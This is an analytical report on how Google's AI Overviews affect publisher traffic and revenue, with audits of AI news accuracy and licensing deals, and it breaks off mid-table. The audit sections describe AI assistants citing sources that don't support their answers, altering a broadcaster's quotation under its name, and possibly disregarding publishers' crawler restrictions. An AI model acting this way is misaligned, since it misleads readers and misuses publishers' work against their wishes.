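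Google also took a financial risk. In July 2024, its executives reviewed ideas for bringing Gemini into search, including a conversational mode much like the later AI Mode. One of their guiding principles was "Preserve ads revenue". Yet AI Mode has earned less than ordinary search. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, this was one reason that growth in search revenue slowed for a second straight quarter. A company with no rivals would have had less reason to move a billion people to a less profitable product. The effect on revenue was modest, though, since search revenue still grew by 17 percent in the second quarter.

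Google's dominance better explains the terms. In April 2024, Google sent the New York Times about 250 million visits, according to Similarweb figures reported by Digiday. ChatGPT sent about 23 million to all websites outside OpenAI combined. A publisher could block OpenAI's crawlers and lose few visits, but it would lose too many by blocking Google's.

Microsoft, which has far less power in search, offered publishers a better choice. In September 2023 it said they could use an existing tag, "noarchive", to keep pages out of Bing's chatbot while leaving them in its search results. The comparison isn't exact, because Bing's chatbot was more separate from search than AI Overviews are, but it shows that at least one search company could offer such a choice. Still, a company's lack of dominance doesn't guarantee publishers good terms. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with some publishers, but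 others have sued it for using their work without permission.

Google's dominance also affected its AI rivals. In 2024, OpenAI asked to ground ChatGPT's answers in Google's search results, and the District Court records that Google declined. Google did agree to supply results to Meta. It could decide which competitors had access to its index, while its own AI products could always use it.

Competition mostly explains why Google launched AI answers, while its dominance in search mostly explains why it gave publishers so little control over them. The two may also have reinforced each other. If publishers could have left AI Overviews without penalty, enough of them might have done so to make Google's answers worse than ChatGPT's. That risk would have given Google a competitive reason to refuse them the choice, and its dominance allowed it to do so. A stronger ChatGPT would not necessarily have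 helped publishers, because they also needed another search engine that could send them as many readers as Google did.

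## What AI answers do to clicks and publisher traffic

Google gave publishers no practical way to stay out of AI Overviews while remaining in search, and many publishers say the feature has reduced their traffic. This claim is hard to check from ordinary traffic records. Google shows Overviews mostly for questions, and people who want a single fact might have left without clicking anyway. Comparing traffic before and after the launch doesn't isolate the effect of Overviews either, because readers started using chatbots in the same period.

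### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, decided at random who would see Google's AI Overviews. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left Google's results unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's AI Mode whenever they searched.

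Over 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their behavior to suit the researchers. About 41 percent of their searches triggered an Overview or would have done so if the extension hadn't hidden it. For those searches, PPC Land and Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* report these results from the paper's June revision:

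| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, excluding ads | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks followed by a return to the results page | About 40% | About 40% |
| Visits that ended within 10 seconds | About 18% | About 18% |

Showing a Google AI Overview cut clicks by 39.8 percent and made a zero-click search 34.5 percent more likely, according to the abstract of the revised paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026). The April draft reported a 38 percent fall in clicks. The revision counts 68,089 searches from the same experiment, down from 70,132. The dropped searches probably explain the change, which is 0.01 clicks per search in each group.

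Two checks support the result. The groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no Overview, where the extension changed nothing. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, the pattern reversed.

Google's decision to show Overviews led to fewer clicks for other websites, but the experiment found no sign that it reduced clicks on Google's ads. In the April draft, participants clicked on ads about twice per 100 searches whether or not they saw an Overview, though ad clicks were too rare for the experiment to detect a small change.

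Participants reported little benefit afterward. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that people might forget a small convenience by the end of two weeks. The survey did detect a large drop in satisfaction among participants sent to AI Mode, whose ratings were 1.14 points lower than the ordinary group's. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 across all of the ordinary group's searches. But many people dropped out of the AI Mode group or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

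### Which clicks disappear

More than 87 percent of the Overviews appeared at the very top of the page. Hiding these raised clicks by 88 percent, which means showing them cut clicks by about 47 percent. Overviews further down had no detectable effect. Google chose the positions, so searches with an Overview at the top may have differed from the others in other ways, and the result doesn't prove that moving an Overview down the page would restore the clicks.

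The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. People clicked it in about 12 of every 100 searches when an Overview appeared above it, compared with 23 when the extension hid the Overview. Links inside the Overviews did little to make up for this loss. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that these links drew only about 8 percent of clicks.

Overviews appeared on 53 percent of searches for information, but on only 15 percent of searches for a particular website and 6 percent of those for something to buy or do. Clicks fell measurably only on searches for information, though the samples for the other two types were small. A newspaper whose readers search for it by name is therefore better protected than a site that relies on people searching for general information, such as how mortgages work.

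### How far the experiment reaches

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to be fairly active on Google. The study excluded phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 people, according to their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). With about 1,000, they could not estimate effects for small groups of searches, and they give no separate figure for news. After the study, on 28 August 2026, Google began automatically expanding some Overviews into longer answers that push the links further down, according to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a marketing company's article.

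A more important limit for the question of competition is that the experiment measures only how Overviews affect people who keep using Google. It can't show what would have happened if Google had never launched Overviews, because some of those people might have taken their questions to ChatGPT. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people who adopted chatbots stopped asking Google their questions but saw about as many search ads as before. The 39.8 percent is therefore probably more than Google could have saved publishers by holding back on its own.

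### What people do in ordinary browsing

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Its paper *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

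These percentages are much lower than the click rates in the experiment, partly because the two teams counted differently. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded clicks directly. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April and checked whether the next page each person had visited was among the links it found. Search results change from day to day, especially for news, so this method would have missed some clicks.

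Pew's comparison also has a weakness that the experiment avoids, because the searches that triggered Overviews differed from those that didn't. Fortune (2025) reports that 60 percent of searches beginning with a question word triggered an Overview, compared with 8 percent of those with only one or two words. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording and length of each search and for differences in how often people click. Searches with Overviews were still less likely to lead to a click, but the size of the gap depended on the search. By their coefficients, the odds of a click are roughly half lower with an Overview on the shortest searches, but only about a fifth lower on a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, and the second estimate is imprecise.

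The experiment suggests that such comparisons may have only a small bias. In the April draft, people who saw Google's normal pages clicked 0.38 times per search with an Overview and 0.63 times without one, a drop of 40 percent. The true effect in the same data was a drop of 38 percent, because the searches that triggered Overviews would have drawn almost as many clicks without them as the other searches did. This makes Pew's result more credible, although Google was showing Overviews on far fewer searches in 2025.

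Publishers and marketing companies report larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is a worst case, and it comes from a company seeking regulation. The marketing company Seer Interactive found that clicks fell by 61 percent between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with Overviews, but they also fell by 41 percent on searches without them. Something else was also reducing clicks, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of Overviews.

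Zero-click searches were rising before Google introduced AI Overviews. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) cites figures from the research firm SparkToro, based on Similarweb's estimates of web traffic. The share of Google searches that ended without a click was 49 percent in 2019, 60 percent in 2024 and 68 percent in the first four months of 2026. The rise has sped up since 2024, which is consistent with Overviews adding to an older trend.

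### Google's reply

Google said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Its executives also argue that Overviews mainly remove worthless visits. Reid, the head of Google Search, says they reduce "bounce clicks", where a person opens a page and leaves almost at once, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

The experiment's results don't support that claim. The extra visits that websites received when the extension hid Overviews were no worse than the rest. About the same share of visits ended within 10 seconds, people returned to the results about as often, and they spent about as long on the sites. Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the experiment could not observe. Sen told Seufert that Google might also have found differences in larger samples or in particular groups of users. Google is the company best placed to run this experiment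 on millions of people, but it hasn't published the data behind its claim.

Google also argues that people search more when searching is easier. The experiment was too small to detect the 1.5 to 2 percent rise in searches that Reid reported in court, but a rise of that size would fall far short of replacing the lost clicks. Across all searches, including those without Overviews, participants who saw Overviews made about a sixth fewer clicks per search, so they would have had to search about 20 percent more often for websites to get the same number of clicks.

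Google's strongest argument concerns total traffic. Nick Fox, another Google executive, said in May 2025 that "the web is thriving", and some of the data that summer supported his claim. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that Google's share of traffic to 565 American and British news sites had been stable. The figures, from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, included Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching, so growth in Discover can hide a decline in search. Within months, Chartbeat's data showed traffic from both falling.

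More recent figures still partly support Google. Southern (2026) reports in *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows* that visits to the top million websites have fallen 12 percent from an earlier peak, but visits to sites outside the top 100 have barely changed. The web as a whole can therefore keep most of its visitors while Google sends far fewer to publishers.

### From one search to a whole site

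If Overviews reduce clicks by 40 percent on the searches where they appear, a publisher's total search traffic falls by less, because some of its visits come from searches without them. Suppose Overviews appear on a quarter of the searches that lead to a news site, and every search would draw the same number of clicks without them. Of every 1,000 visits the site would otherwise get from search, 250 would come from searches with Overviews. The site loses 40 percent of those, or 100 visits, so its search traffic falls by 10 percent.

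If the searches with Overviews would have drawn only half as many clicks as the others, they would have supplied 125 visits alongside the other 750. The site then loses 50 visits out of 875, or about 6 percent. The effect on the whole site depends on how much of its traffic comes from search:

| Clicks that Overview searches would have drawn | Loss of search visits | Loss of all visits, if 60% come from search | Loss of all visits, if 20% do |
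|---|---|---|---|
| As many as other searches | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Half as many | 5.7% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

The last column matters because publishers often count all visits from Google together. PPC Land reports that Discover supplied about two-thirds of Google's traffic to news organisations, so a site that gets 60 percent of its visits from Google may get only about 20 percent from search. Agarwal and Sen's results support the first row, because the searches with Overviews in their sample would have drawn nearly as many clicks as the rest without them. News searches may differ.

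A site that mostly explains things would lose more. With Overviews on 53 percent of its searches and the same 40 percent cut, it would lose about 21 percent of its search visits. If 80 percent of its traffic came from search, it would lose 17 percent of all its visits.

### Publishers' traffic since 2024

Publishers' actual losses from search have been larger than this. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 percent between November 2024 and November 2025, and visits from Google Discover fell by 21 percent, according to Chartbeat data in a Reuters Institute report summarised in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. By September 2026, the annual decline in search visits had reached 40 percent, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*.

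The effect of Overviews measured in the experiment can't easily explain a decline this large. Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about a sixth in total, and that loss built up since their launch in 2024, while Chartbeat's sites were losing a third or more in a single year. News publishers may be more exposed than the average website, and Overviews have spread to more searches. But part of the decline probably has other causes, such as AI Mode, chatbots, changes in Google's rankings or less interest in the news after the 2024 election.

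Chatbots replace few of the visits publishers have lost. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots combined still supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' referrals.

Total traffic has held up much better than search traffic. Page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal for a year without a major election. In North America, search supplied 12 percent of publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21 percent a year earlier, while overall traffic held steady (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*).

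Some of the traffic that replaces lost clicks is less valuable than it looks. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) shows that clicks from one page of a site to another, which come from readers already there, rose from about 38 to 41 percent of page views at news and media sites. Visits without a traceable origin, from emails, messages and apps, rose from about 7 to 10 percent across Chartbeat's network. A publisher can keep its page views this way while reaching fewer new readers, and the damage might show up only later, when fewer people subscribe.

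### Small publishers and breaking news

Smaller publishers lost a larger share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60 percent at publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 percent at those with up to 100,000, and 22 percent at larger ones. Well-known publishers get more searches for their own names, which Overviews seem to affect little, and more direct visits. Chartbeat's figures could exaggerate the pattern if it grouped publishers by their recent size, since some would then count as small because they had lost their search traffic.

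Even large publishers can lose traffic if they depend on search. Ziff Davis, known for its technology and gaming sites, said its visits from ordinary Google results had fallen by about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Much of what such sites publish is advice and reviews, which an AI answer can condense more easily than a developing story.

Google often treats breaking news differently from other searches, so the effect on publisher traffic has also differed. On Election Day in November 2026, Google showed live results and a box of news links called Top Stories instead of Overviews. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that clicks to news publishers rose eightfold, and that the share of people who clicked when they saw a publisher's link rose from 2.6 to 6.3 percent, a factor of about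 2.4. If both figures use the same baseline, publishers' links also appeared about 3.3 times as often. The higher click rate may be due as much to the election as to the missing Overviews, since people following a close race want more than a summary.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Wikipedia data to study the first months of Google's AI Overviews. Wikipedia isn't a news publisher, but it releases monthly figures on how many readers reach each article from search engines, and it has versions of the same articles in many languages. Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until 2025. The study compared search traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, before and after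 the American launch. If English search traffic fell more than German or French traffic, Overviews were the likely reason.

English Wikipedia's traffic from search fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German edition and 4.82 percent relative to the French edition, or about 100 million visits a month. The effect on readers who could see Google's AI Overviews must have been larger, since only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole decline, they made roughly 13 percent fewer visits from search. The true figure may be lower, because Google brought Overviews to other countries later in 2024.

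The comparison assumes that without Overviews, traffic in the different languages would have followed the same path. The researchers found no earlier break in the trend, but the result depends considerably on which language English is compared with. Measured against Japanese articles over a shorter period, the English decline was 16.5 percent. OpenAI also released GPT-4o in the month that Overviews launched. If English speakers adopted it faster than German and French speakers, some of the measured decline would be due to GPT-4o rather than Overviews.

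Older services that collected links often helped publishers. Google News showed people what was available and sent them elsewhere to read it, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that Spanish news sites lost traffic when it closed in Spain. Wikipedia, however, lost visits even though it is one of the sources that AI summaries cite most.

### Revenue and jobs

There is much less evidence about money. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90 percent. Both losses are far larger than the experiment would predict for an average site. Small sites that depend on a few popular searches can do much worse than average, but nobody has separated the effect of Overviews on these two sites from the effects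 of Google's ranking changes or other problems.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate of advertising income gives a rough idea of the loss for a more typical publisher. They put that income at $9 to $31 per thousand page views, based on about five ads per page. If a site would have had 10 million page views a month and loses 6 percent of them, as in the worse case above, it loses 600,000 page views. Those are worth about $5,400 to $18,500 a month, or $65,000 to $220,000 a year, which would pay for roughly one to three reporters at $75,000 each. The estimate leaves out subscriptions the lost visitors might have bought and any income from licensing articles to AI companies.

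The number of newsroom jobs lost because of AI answers is unknown, partly because publishers were cutting staff long before 2024. A publisher that loses search traffic can also respond by raising prices, spending less on marketing or dropping the articles that AI Overviews replace most easily. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who expected search referrals to fall by 43 percent over three years. Managers who expect such a drop may stop hiring people to write for search before it happens.

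### Whether there will be less to summarise

The best evidence that AI answers discourage people from producing the material those answers draw on comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite two studies that found lower participation and fewer new questions after ChatGPT's launch. On Wikipedia, articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did, but the evidence that people also edited them less is weaker.

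By contrast, Zhang and colleagues, in another study they cite, found that Reddit had more comments and more commenters after Overviews began drawing on its discussions. Overviews link to Reddit unusually often, so it may have gained visibility that most publishers don't get.

Reporters need a salary, unlike people who answer questions on Stack Overflow for recognition or to be helpful, so a publisher with other income can keep paying them after its search traffic has gone. When a publisher does cut back, explanation and advice are most at risk, but other sites can often supply these. Coverage of a council meeting is harder to replace, because an AI system has nothing to retrieve if no reporter attended. No study has yet measured whether AI answers have become less complete because publishers produce less, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimates exclude this longer-term effect.

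## How accurate AI answers about the news are

People who read an AI answer about the news and never open the article rarely find out whether the answer was right. Journalists and researchers have tested this by asking AI products questions and checking the replies. In some tests, the best product got about 5 percent of answers wrong. In another test, 90 percent of answers failed in some way. The results differ largely because the testers asked different questions and counted different faults.

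### The broadcasters' audit

In February 2025, the BBC reported significant problems in more than half of the AI answers about the news that it had collected. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then helped the BBC repeat the test in 18 countries and 14 languages. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, all based on ones their audiences had asked. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

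Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common fault. In 31 percent of answers, the assistant gave no source, cited a page that didn't support the claim or described its sources in a way nobody could verify. Twenty percent had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity.

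The assistants had the most trouble with stories that were still changing. 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The 45 percent figure includes correct answers with bad links, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. The raters also worked for broadcasters that want AI companies to give them more control and more prominent links. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, EBU members hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU's campaign for regulation was still relying on the 2025 results in July 2026.

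### Four kinds of error, and who pays for them

Some answers are wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the disinformation research group ISD, found that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the US midterm elections as November 4 instead of November 3.

Other answers were out of date. Before California's primary, some chatbots described a candidate's 2020 run for president without mentioning that he was now running for governor, according to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026). This happened when the models relied on their training instead of searching the web.

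One Gemini answer in the EBU's audit had both a wrong source and an altered quotation. Radio France had asked whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. Gemini credited its answer to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. It also presented a line from a Radio France comedy segment as news, changing the line's tense and adding "no, no" to the end.

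Radio France's evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading false information under the broadcaster's name. In a BBC survey, 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors, and people held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, so the actual loss of trust may be smaller. Still, some of the harm from the AI company's mistake falls on a publisher that did not write the answer and may never see it.

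AI products also repeat other people's mistakes. In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented its results, which had appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) points out that the New York Times and other well-known compilers of polls had also used the fake results.

### From finding an article to answering questions about it

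The best-known early test of citations came from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in March 2025. Researchers there gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and link to it. ChatGPT's search tool answered all 200 queries, but was completely right on 28 percent and completely wrong on 57 percent. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37 percent. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) says these numbers have not improved, but its newer evidence comes from tests that set different tasks.

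Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they used an AI model to write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 questions in all, and gave them to six models that could search the web. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent and GPT-5 85.0 percent.

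Multiple choice makes the task easier. Accuracy on one day's questions was 87 percent with answer options and about 71 percent without them. Slightly false questions, like those a reader might ask after misremembering a story, lowered accuracy more. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on questions without false details scored between 19 and 70 percent on these, and the worst model accepted the invented fact 64 percent of the time.

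More than 70 percent of the errors in the main test happened because the model found nothing useful or found a different source from the one it needed. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave a figure of 10 to 12 percent. A model that repeated the English figure was marked wrong. Accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and about 90 percent in each of the other languages.

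If searching is the main weakness, the differences between products may depend more on access to good search results than on how carefully each company tests. Google, which made two of the top three models, has the best search index and, as an earlier section noted, refused to supply search results to OpenAI.

Access to publishers' pages also affects accuracy. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never did. The BBC asks AI crawlers not to access its pages, and Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's higher rate may reflect less strict compliance with such requests. If so, competition to give accurate answers could reward companies that ignore publishers' wishes.

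A link is also weak evidence that an answer is right. GPT-5 gave a source in 98 percent of its answers but came fifth out of six for accuracy. In early 2026, a study commissioned by the New York Times found that Google's AI Overviews often cited pages that did not support the answer. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) puts the rate at 37 to 56 percent, depending on the model behind the Overview.

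### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Someone who gets the wrong registration deadline from an AI product may lose the chance to vote. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, using common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into going to the polls on the wrong day. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 percent.

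According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results through the web interface. If so, missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

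Anthropic had a reasonable point about method. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models' answers to election questions and rated about half of them inaccurate, according to Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*. Those testers also acknowledged that developer interfaces do not always answer as the public products do. In February 2024, Anthropic announced a trial in which Claude would direct people with voting questions to an official-information site run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. In mid-October 2026, 650 KENI's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* reported that Anthropic would add Democracy Works' data to Claude itself, so the October test may include answers from before that change.

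ISD's audit in September found a similar overall rate. Six percent of answers to its general questions in English were inaccurate and another 6 percent were outdated, while 16 percent were incomplete or unclear.

Forum AI's results in May were much worse. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics and had experts judge the answers, according to *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author was one of the experts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. But Forum AI asked about politics more broadly, and a long answer about a policy dispute leaves more room for error than an answer about a deadline.

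### Whether errors have fallen as the race sped up

Errors in AI answers about the news should fall over time if competition rewards reliability, but persist or rise if it mainly pushes companies to rush out new models. Four comparisons over time provide evidence on this. The figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, measure how often chatbots repeated false claims that its staff put to them.

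| What the testers counted | Earlier | Later | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC: answers with a significant problem | 51% (published February 2025) | 37% (mid-2025) | Updated method and questions |
| States United: ChatGPT answers with a factual error | 8.2% (autumn 2025) | 0% (early 2026) | Three states instead of six |
| NewsGuard: prompts that led chatbots to repeat a false claim | 18% (August 2024) | 35% (August 2025) | Chatbots stopped declining to answer |
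| Suzgun and colleagues: wrong answers about recent news, best system | About 40% (2022) | About 4% (2026) | Different questions, more languages |

Three of the four fell, two of them steeply. States United also recorded a fall from 6.9 percent to zero for Google, but partway through the second round Google began answering many election questions with a plain list of links, which contains no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's answers contained no errors either, but they often left things out, and 89 percent of those about who was running for governor omitted at least one candidate.

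NewsGuard's figure rose partly because chatbots became more willing to answer. They declined 31 percent of its prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, so the share they handled correctly also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. But the share of their answers that contained a false claim rose too, from 26 to 35 percent. The broadcasters also saw refusals fall, from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. Competition could explain the change, since a chatbot that declines a question may lose the user to one that answers it. But no developer is known to have given that reason, and users would complain about refusals even if they had only one chatbot to choose from.

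On balance, AI answers have become more factually accurate while companies have been releasing models faster, which counts against the simple claim that haste makes answers less accurate. It doesn't show that competition makes them more reliable, because models have improved at almost everything since 2022, and a less hurried industry might have reduced errors further. These audits can't settle the question because they can't compare companies under different amounts of competitive pressure. Even the ranking of products varies between tests. Gemini came last in the broadcasters' audit, which penalised poor sourcing, and first in Suzgun and colleagues' test, which scored only the facts.

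Competition can reward accuracy only if customers notice it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. The BBC found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. People who don't check or doubt an answer won't switch to a more reliable product. Companies have more reason to fix errors that become public, as Google did after the AI Overview mistakes of May 2024. Election audits also make errors public.

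The total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if more people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the share of people who do so rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026. If each user asked as many questions as before, a fall in the error rate as large as the one in the BBC's figures would not quite offset the growth in users.

As obvious mistakes get rarer, auditors are finding subtler faults. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor context and judgment. Chatbots' accuracy should also be compared with that of what people would otherwise read. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. An expert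 told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine.

### News written by machines

Language models also write some of the news that other models then search. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers by Russell and colleagues (2025), which found that AI had written all or part of about 9 percent of new articles. These articles were most common in small local papers, and newspapers seldom disclosed the use of AI. The audit covered established newspapers, so its figure excludes sites that publish machine-written articles with little or no human oversight. NewsGuard had counted 1,271 such sites by May 2025.

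The marketing company Graphite ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles and estimated in October 2025 that AI was writing about half of new articles on the web. The sample included product pages and advice as well as news, and such software sometimes mistakes human writing for AI writing. Graphite also found that people had written most of the articles Google showed in its results, so AI-written text is probably a much smaller share of what readers see than of what is published.

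Competition between AI developers may have contributed by making it cheaper to generate text and so to run such a site. But the sites earn money from advertising, so they would have a reason to use a cheap model even if the company selling it had no rivals. Neither the newspaper audit nor the web estimate measures how much of the growth came from price competition. Small local papers, which have also lost the largest share of their search traffic, may be using AI because they can't afford reporters, but Russell and colleagues' figures don't show why.

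## Payment, lawsuits and competition rules between publishers and AI companies

Competition between AI companies may hurt publishers, because a company that copies articles without asking can release its product sooner and more cheaply than one that stops to negotiate. But it also gives publishers several possible customers for current news, whereas the older arrangement, in which publishers allowed copying in return for visits, left most of them dependent on Google. Whether publishers gain from having more buyers depends on whether they can refuse to sell, since an AI company has little reason to pay for articles it can take for free.

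### Who pays, and how much

OpenAI signed its first deal with a news organisation, the Associated Press, in July 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have since paid publishers, but most of the contracts are secret. The Wall Street Journal reported the sums below for the New York Times and for its parent company, News Corp. Adweek worked out the figure for People Inc., then called Dotdash Meredith, from its owner's financial results. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) gives the figure for Google's deals.

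| Buyer | Publisher | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp (2024) | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| OpenAI | People Inc. (2024) | At least $16 million a year |
| Amazon | The New York Times (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Google | The Guardian and the Financial Times (by August 2026) | Single-figure millions a year |

A license may cover training, the display of extracts, the use of new articles in answers, or all three. Even the better-known deals are small compared with what a large publisher earns from its readers. Amazon's payment, for example, is just under 1 percent of the Times's annual revenue.

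Publishers can often sell the same articles to more than one AI company, which is the clearest benefit they get from rivalry between those companies. People Inc., for example, has made deals with Microsoft, which pays according to use, and with Meta. But few publishers benefit in this way. Ponsford reports that OpenAI typically signs one major publisher in each country and that Anthropic has signed none. More than 200 publications have joined Google's AI program, compared with 2,800 in Google News Showcase, through which Google has paid to display news since 2020.

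Small publishers, which have lost the largest share of their search traffic, are also among the least likely to be paid by AI companies, because one publisher's news is easy to replace with another's. If five newspapers report the same budget, an AI company needs access to only one of them to answer a question about it. A small publisher has something scarce to sell only when it reports news that nobody else does.

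### A fee compared with the lost visits

One major publisher told Ponsford that it planned to accept Google's offer after weighing the money against the traffic it was losing to AI Overviews. The calculation below is a rough version of that comparison for an imaginary news site. It makes four assumptions:

- Google pays $6 million a year, which is within the reported range.
- Without any decline, the site would get 60 million visits a month from Google search, or 720 million a year.
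- Each lost visit would have produced one page view.
- Advertising earns $20 per thousand page views, the middle of the $9 to $31 range in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study of Wikipedia.

The result depends on how much of the fall in traffic one attributes to Google's AI answers. The lowest rate in the table comes from a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers. Digiday reports that visits from Google search to the trade body's news members were down by a median of 7 percent in May and June 2025.

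| Fall in visits from search | Visits lost in a year | Advertising lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
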